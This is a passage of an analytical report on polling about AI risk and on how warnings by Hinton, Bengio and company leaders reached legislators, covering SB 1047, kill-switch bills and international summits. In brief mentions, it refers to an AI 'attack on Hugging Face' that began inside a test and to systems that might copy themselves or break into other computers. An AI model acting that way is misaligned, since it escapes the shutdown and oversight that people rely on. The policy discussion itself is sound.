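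Some people will also agree with almost any statement about a subject they rarely think about. YouGov polled 1,770 Americans for Yahoo in October 2025, and 61% said AI would likely never surpass human intelligence. Most also expected it to destroy humanity one day, according to the headline of Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). Both could be true, since an AI less intelligent than humans could still start a war, but it is doubtful that so many respondents had that in mind.

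Even people who expect extinction may not treat it as urgent. In a poll of 3,008 voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two. Jain (2026) presents this as indifference in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Some of these voters may doubt that politicians can do anything about it, and others may have said "likely" without really believing it. Similarly, Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 72% of Americans said they worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects.

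### Too fast for most people

Answers are more consistent on questions about the pace of AI development. In October 2026, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

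Reuters and Ipsos asked in September whether slowing AI development would be good or bad. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% said good and 13% said bad, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), from the same week, found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

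People had given similar answers in April 2023, so the warnings of 2026 may not explain the 55% support found that September, a few days after Amodei called for a slowdown. In 2023, YouGov found that 58 to 61% supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on how it described the idea. Rethink Priorities got 51% with a more neutral description, which mentioned that some technology leaders disagreed. Open opposition may have shrunk, from 19 to 25% in 2023 to 13% in 2026, although more people were unsure in the later poll.

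### Why worry jumped in 2023

The 2023 jump is the best evidence for the view that warnings changed public opinion. The pause letter, Hinton's departure and the CAIS statement all came between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023. But so did the release of GPT-4 and the months in which ChatGPT became famous, which could also explain the jump.

These explanations are hard to separate because Bengio and Hinton were responding to the new models. If the same models also frightened the public, worry and warnings would have risen together even if nobody had listened to an expert.

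Worry about AI rose slightly less among young adults than among older ones, though the young were the first to take up chatbots in large numbers. Between 2022 and 2023, Pew's measure of concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30, by 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and by 16 in both older groups. If using chatbots had been the main cause, the young should have had the largest increase. People who had never opened ChatGPT evidently became worried too, probably because of what they heard in the news or from other people. This makes it more plausible that warnings played a part, but the news that spring was full of stories about cheating students, fake pictures and lost jobs, which could also have worried people.

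YouGov's question tests the effect of the warnings more directly, because it asks about the danger that Hinton and the CAIS statement described. The 46% in April came before both warnings. If they had a large and lasting effect, the share should have been higher in November, but it was three points lower. It could have risen temporarily in between. The pause letter, which was less than two weeks old at the time of the April poll, could have contributed to the 46%, but YouGov has no earlier reading to compare it with. YouGov also asked the April question last of three, and the first two may have influenced the answers.

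Britain has earlier polling on this than the United States does. In 2016, 5% of Britons chose robots or AI when YouGov asked them for up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that the share rose by 10 points between February 2022 and 2023, after six years of tracking. YouGov connects the rise with both ChatGPT and the CAIS statement, but more than a year passed between the two readings, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

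Britons had begun to take the danger from AI more seriously before ChatGPT existed and before Hinton began to warn the public. In YouGov's 2016 poll, 27% thought the government should have plans for threats from robots or AI. By 2022, that share had grown more than the share for any other threat YouGov listed.

The warnings may well have contributed to the 2023 jump, and in the experiments a single article or video moved some people's estimates by a few points. But they are unlikely to have caused all 14 points. The strongest objection is that concern about extinction, the subject of the most prominent warnings, did not rise after Hinton and the CAIS signatories spoke, while general unease about AI in daily life did.

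### Jobs and the young

Overall concern in Pew's surveys has been flat since 2023, but concern has changed within age groups. It rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. A warning that everyone heard in the same way would not raise concern in one group and lower it in another.

Fear of job losses fits better with the idea that opinion moved as the warnings came. Pew asked in 2024 and 2026 whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share saying yes rose from 64% to 71%, with the largest increase among young people.

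| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 → 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% → 73% (+12) | 39% → 55% (+16) |
| 30–49 | 66% → 74% (+8) | 47% → 51% (+4) |
| 65 and over | 58% → 63% (+5) | 59% → 59% (0) |
| 50–64 | 69% → 72% (+3) | 56% → 47% (−9) |

The more a group's fear for jobs grew, the more its general concern grew. With only four groups, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24, so this evidence is only suggestive. Causation could also run the other way, if young people who dislike AI for other reasons become more likely to believe that it will take jobs. Fear for jobs cannot be the whole explanation, because it grew a little among people aged 50 to 64, who became much less concerned overall.

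Gallup found the same shift among young adults. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. The share of this age group who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a single year.

Fear for jobs is a poor explanation for concern about extinction, because the two moved in opposite directions. In August 2024, 48% of American workers told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. By June 2025 that share had fallen to 31%, while concern about the end of the human race had risen.

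### Parties and data centres

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but Democrats are now more worried. According to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys. In June 2025 the parties were nearly level, at 50 and 51%. By June 2026, 56% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, compared with 49% of Republicans. The gap between the parties shifted by about 22 points in three years, while the national figure did not change.

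People often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from signals sent by their own side's politicians, which political scientists call party cues. Trump, who wants AI to develop fast and has few rules for it, became president in January 2025. This may have reassured Republicans and worried Democrats. Views of AI companies changed in the same direction. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats saw them similarly in 2024, but that Democrats had almost no favourable view of them two years later.

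In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, about three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. By then Trump had publicly rejected the calls for a slowdown. The gap may partly reflect how party supporters responded to him, but without an earlier AP-NORC reading, nobody can tell how long it had existed.

Party cues do not fully determine public opinion on AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI in July 2026. Politicians' positions do not split cleanly by party either, since both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon have called for the federal government to act.

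People also dislike AI because of data centres, the buildings full of computers that run it. In March 2026, 65% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they opposed building one in their community. Their main complaints were electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). People can hold all of these complaints without having heard warnings from experts such as Hinton.

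In the same poll, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Over the same eleven months, the share who expected AI to cut job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Fear for jobs, objections to data centres and public warnings were all in the news that year, so the rise in general pessimism can't be attributed to any one of them.

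The spread of chatbots is a less convincing explanation for this period than for 2023. The share of Americans who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since then, according to Pew Research Center (2026), but Pew's measure of concern has not changed. About half of adults still do not use chatbots. YouGov found in June 2025 that 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, about twice the share of the general public. But people who like AI are more likely to use it, so this does not show that using AI makes people like it.

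### September 2026

Warnings and incidents came so close together in the summer and autumn of 2026 that their effects on public opinion would be hard to separate in almost any poll. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack, the full reports, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown all came between 21 July and 12 September.

Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March whether AI is having a positive or negative impact on society. The share saying negative was 36% in August and 39% in the four days to 20 September, the highest so far. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same size, the difference would have to be nearly four points to be statistically significant, so opinion may not have moved.

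In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. If the three-point rise was real and the companies' calls caused all of it, a net 4 in every 100 people who had followed the news changed their answer. The margin of error also allows for a true rise of almost seven points, which would make it about 10 in 100. Either way, most people who heard the calls gave the answer they would have given anyway.

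This is weaker evidence than it seems that the warnings failed to persuade people, because the question was about what AI is doing to society now, and Amodei was warning about what it might do within a year. Someone could find him entirely convincing and still think that AI has been useful so far. A warning also can't increase the number of worried people if its listeners were already worried.

The 69% may be too high as well, since people like to seem well informed, and those who said they followed the news about the companies' calls may only have read a headline. In the Rutgers survey, 59% of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works, but when respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they scored 48% on average, about what guessing would produce. In August, most people in Engagious' focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face attack.

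### What data would separate the causes

The most useful study would ask the same people about extinction, jobs, electricity bills and politics before and after a prominent warning, and find out who had come across it. If people who heard the warning became more worried about extinction but no more worried about electricity bills, that would be fairly good evidence that the warning caused the change.

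Comparing listeners with non-listeners only once is much less informative. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, 36% of all Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Knowledge might cause worry, or worried people might read more about AI. If a poll in September 2026 found that the 69% were gloomier than the rest, the cause would be unclear for the same reason.

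If a big survey happens to be under way when somebody like Coxon resigns, researchers can also compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after it. The two groups should otherwise be similar, provided that the survey reaches the same kinds of people every day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 36% to 39%, the survey would need about 4,100 people before the event and as many after it, more than three times the number that Reuters and Ipsos interviewed in September.

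Comparing countries could help test whether party cues and data centres explain changes in concern. If concern rose as much in Britain as in the United States that September, American politics would be a poor explanation. Pollsters would have to ask the same question in both countries in the same weeks, and use the same wording in the next poll.

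## Whose warnings reach governments?

Scientists and company leaders who warn about AI have little trouble getting politicians to listen, but much more trouble getting laws passed. In May 2023, Altman asked American senators to regulate his industry. In December 2026, Congress still had no clear consensus on what a law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

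People who warn about AI risk can get three things from a government. Access means officials listen to them. Stated agreement means officials say in public that the danger is real or that someone should act. Binding action means a law or order that the government can enforce with penalties. Access and stated agreement are poor evidence of influence, because a senator who invites Geoffrey Hinton may already share his views, and signing a declaration commits a government to very little.

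### The Senate hearings of 2023

Hinton quickly gained access to policymakers. In the week he left Google, he said he was getting a request to talk every two minutes. Fortune reported that he would share his views with the White House and Bernie Sanders, though he was not optimistic that anything could be done.

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, alongside Gary Marcus and an executive from IBM. Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models. Marcus wanted a safety review before release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. The senators were friendly. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the agency, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

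In July the same subcommittee heard Bengio, Russell and Amodei. The Press Herald reported that Blumenthal presented the hearing as a chance to collect ideas for regulating AI, and that all three witnesses offered some. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Russell asked for a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself.

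An early warner, a late warner and a company leader therefore had the same access on the same day. Their ideas were fairly common in Washington. The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington rushing to put guardrails on AI* lists three that were popular that summer: a new agency, legal liability for developers, and more openness about how models work.

Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate's Democratic majority, held closed meetings with experts and executives in the autumn. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, was among 23 experts invited to the second. He complained that Congress was moving too slowly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. Members of Congress proposed 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 the year before, but none became a general AI law.

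The binding action was President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which required companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. Biden's worries came from fiction as well as from scientists. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told AP that Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which an AI goes rogue. Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

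### Bletchley and the report that Bengio chairs

Two days after Biden's order, Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies also agreed to let governments test new models before release. Neither the declaration nor the testing agreement included penalties for breaking it.

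The summit also commissioned a review of the science, now called the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio became its chair. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts contribute to it, and around 30 countries nominate members of its advisory panel.

No one else warning about AI has been given such an official role, but the role limits what Bengio can say. The report reviews what AI can do, what might go wrong and which safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. It also has to describe its contributors' disagreements. These limits make the report more credible than an essay by Bengio alone, but they also make it easier for a government to welcome the report without doing anything.

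Support for the summits soon weakened. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. A year later, *Time* reported that the United States had declined to back the second edition of the report. According to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026), warnings like Bengio's largely faded from the headlines once Trump took office and several countries turned to the economic benefits of AI.

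The scientists who warned about AI risk had not lost any standing between the Bletchley and Paris summits, and Hinton had won a Nobel Prize. The change of government in Washington probably explains more of the difference between the two summits than anything the scientists said or did.

### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few surveys that asked politicians the same questions about AI before and after the alarm of 2023. The survey used random samples of elected officials from American counties, towns and cities, and 524 officials answered in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023.

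| Officials' views | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| The same, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| The same, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Overall effect of AI up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Overall effect of AI up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is about three times the margin of error. Different people answered each time, but a change in party makeup can't explain the rise, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans, which should have lowered support.

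The cause of the rise is much harder to establish. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google all came between the two surveys, and the CAIS statement appeared while the second survey was under way. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences, and note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation.

Across both surveys, 83% of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 59% expected more political polarisation. These fears are closer to the concerns of Gebru and Mitchell than to Hinton's, so his warnings may not have been the main reason that officials wanted rules.

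These officials also have very little power over AI companies. Most (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them. The survey does show that Republican politicians were not firmly opposed to regulation, since their support for it rose by 25 points in a year, but no binding federal law followed.

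### California, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The state could have sued developers that didn't comply.

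Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it. Its opponents included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who led the creation of the photograph collection used in the contest that Hinton's team won in 2012.

| Who | Position on SB 1047 | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Bengio, Russell | For | It was the bare minimum for a risk this serious |
| Elon Musk, xAI | For | Governments regulate other products that may endanger the public |
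| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour | The benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs |
| OpenAI | Against | Rules of this kind should come from the federal government |
| Google, Meta | Against | It would hold back innovation |
| LeCun | Against | It rested on an imaginary risk |
| Ng | Against | Rules should cover uses of AI, not the technology itself |
| Li | Against | It would hurt universities, small developers and open-source AI |

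OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 looked odd to people who remembered Altman asking for licences in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had both left the company, wrote that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it when it was actually proposed. Altman had asked senators for a federal agency, so OpenAI could oppose a state law without contradicting him. But SB 1047 was less strict than a licensing requirement, and Congress had produced no alternative.

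Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models according to their size and cost, whether or not they were used for something risky, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. But in the same letter he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

Newsom then asked Li and other academics to help design better rules. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which drew on their report. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it leaves out the duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic endorsed the bill. In September 2026 Newsom signed further AI bills, which OpenAI and Anthropic had backed.

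A bill that Hinton supported and OpenAI opposed failed in 2024, and bills that OpenAI supported became law in 2026. These two results are weak evidence that the companies decide, because if Newsom had ignored OpenAI and tossed a coin each time, there would still have been a one in four chance that both results matched OpenAI's position.

The two cases also differ in too many other ways for a clear comparison. In 2024, eminent scientists and company leaders were on both sides, so Newsom could have believed he was following the science when he listened to Li. Companies tend to support bills they find acceptable, and legislators often weaken bills to win that support. Newsom may have signed the later bills because they were milder, and might have signed them whatever OpenAI thought. The attack on Hugging Face also happened between the two decisions.

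The veto shows that support from Hinton, Bengio and Russell is not enough to make a bill law, even when a legislature agrees with them, but it doesn't show that the companies' opposition stopped the bill. Bills that the scientists supported and every leading company opposed would provide better evidence. If a governor signed several of those, that would be strong evidence against the theory that companies decide which bills become law.

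### Washington after the Hugging Face attack

Congress responded faster to the Hugging Face attack than it had to any warning. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack in July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill resembles what Russell had asked for three years earlier.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. It might not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it, because that attack began inside a test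 and involved an unreleased model. The bill was still in committee in late November.

In September, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown put AI risk on the front pages, and politicians took sides within days. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that he sees AI as a contest the United States must win. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race to China, and wanted Congress to meet with the heads of the AI companies instead. But Anna Paulina Luna, another Republican, called for a special session on AI, and Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators.

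Sanders arranged his own briefing on 16 September. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a bipartisan event on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the announced speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Almost everyone who came was a Democrat. The only Republican was Senator Kennedy, who had questioned Altman in 2023, SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) reports. The session was a briefing, not a hearing, so nobody testified under oath and there is no official record, as HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) notes. The public knows about it only from people who spoke to reporters afterwards.

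Some of them were clearly alarmed. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, said that only the last few minutes remained to get meaningful control of AI agents. Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior species that endangers people would be reason enough to take it seriously, so his view hardly depends on whether Hinton's 10% is right.

The briefing may not have persuaded either of them. Kennedy was already planning a bill the day before it, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill without a full vote, which any senator can prevent. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected because he was worried about the effect on innovation.

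According to Ma, Hinton told the *Atlantic* that lawmakers responded particularly well to a comparison between regulating AI and the FDA's checks on medicines. Marcus had made the same comparison to senators in 2023. It may appeal to politicians because it refers to an agency they already know and does not require them to believe that AI could cause human extinction.

Hinton's advice on speed was less clear. After the briefing he told reporters, "We need to slow down," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). Eight days later he told the *Atlantic* that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. He may want both to slow down and to steer, but a senator drafting a bill would need to know which to put first.

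Company support did not produce a law that month either. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were negotiating rules on catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI was the most supportive of the companies. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). This is some evidence against the idea that politicians simply do what AI companies ask, though OpenAI may have been happier to support talks than a finished bill.

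### The Security Council and the White House accord

Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. The council had already heard from an AI company at its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, when the speakers included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist. The council is unusually powerful for an international body because it can impose obligations on countries. But the United States can veto its resolutions, and Trump had rejected calls to slow down nine days before Altman and Amodei spoke.

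On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg and Huang. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety and leaves room for regulation later. The auditing provision goes some way towards the independent evaluators Amodei had called for inside each company, but the accord is voluntary, and AP reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

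Company leaders clearly had better access to this president than Hinton or Bengio did, but it is less clear that their warnings led to the accord. Huang and Zuckerberg also signed it, although both play down the danger, so signing is weak evidence that someone believes the warnings. An administration that wanted to avoid a law might also have welcomed a voluntary agreement, because it could then show that it had done something.

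Huang's dealings with the government show that access can lead to binding decisions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Huang was offering sales and jobs if the government relaxed a restriction, whereas the warners want it to impose new ones to protect against a disaster that may never happen.

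The government can also restrict the industry quickly when it wants to. A scandal over Nvidia's links to China broke on 29 October 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Officials already had the legal power to do this and broadly agreed that China was a rival, but they had no comparable agreement about extinction risk.

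### Money for Bengio and a hearing for Hinton

On the day of Hinton's briefing in Washington, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was at a conference in Montreal. When someone asked him whether AI poses an existential risk, he did not answer directly. "We take all the risks seriously," he said. But he announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in safe AI developed by Bengio and his non-profit, LawZero.

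Solomon was unusual in offering substantial help to someone who had warned about AI while avoiding the question of whether the warning was right. The investment was probably easier to approve than a law, because it restricts no company and may help Canada build an industry. Prime Minister Mark Carney also called that week for a global "technology stability" body. Gomez, whose company Cohere is Canadian, appeared on the same panel as Solomon. According to CityNews, he objected to a few Silicon Valley companies setting the rules and called figures such as a 10% chance of extinction a "gut vibe check".

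Hinton spoke to the EU's leaders in Dublin on 13 November. He had planned to tell them about Christiano's 18-month timeline, but Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports the meeting without mentioning it. No major decision was due, and most of the leaders it quotes talked afterwards about investment. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, said that Europe needed at least €500 billion for "technological sovereignty", and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said there was no time to lose in building AI companies.

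The leaders' other guest that day was Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, who told them that Europe needed speed and funding. Mistral rejects calls to slow down, according to SITA's *EÚ nechce prehrať preteky v umelej inteligencii* (2026). The public reaction favored Mensch's position much more than Hinton's, but this does not show that Mensch was more persuasive. Freedom Bunker's *“That’s Terrifying”: Godfather Of AI Takes 18-Month Warning To EU Leaders* (2026) says that the leaders came mostly to discuss how to catch up with the United States and China.

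EU leaders discussed AI safety in their session with Hinton, which covered children's rights, elections, the market power of large companies and cyberattacks, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, said that people would trust AI only if there was clear oversight, and that the EU could use its experience with the AI Act to help shape international standards. Estonia and Finland had asked for a joint European response to serious AI incidents before the summit, so Hinton's speech could not have prompted their request. The leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

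### After the American elections

Voters may have changed the prospects for a federal law more than anyone who warned about AI. In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, though some of them could have been angry mainly about electricity bills.

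Politicians began preparing at once. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety group, which plans to investigate incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting, along with audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models. Her rewrite would also let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original would have stopped them from adding duties in several areas. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

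John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator, proposed a special committee on AI because so little had happened since his party brought technology leaders together three years earlier. "There’s a perception that we haven’t done anything," he told reporters. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought another committee made no sense but hoped the two parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV.

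Hinton told reporters in September that Congress had "maybe a year" to act. The new Congress meets in January 2027, so by his estimate it would have a little over eight months. A bill backed by every Democrat would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate. Trump could then veto it. Overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, so the bill would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if everyone voted.
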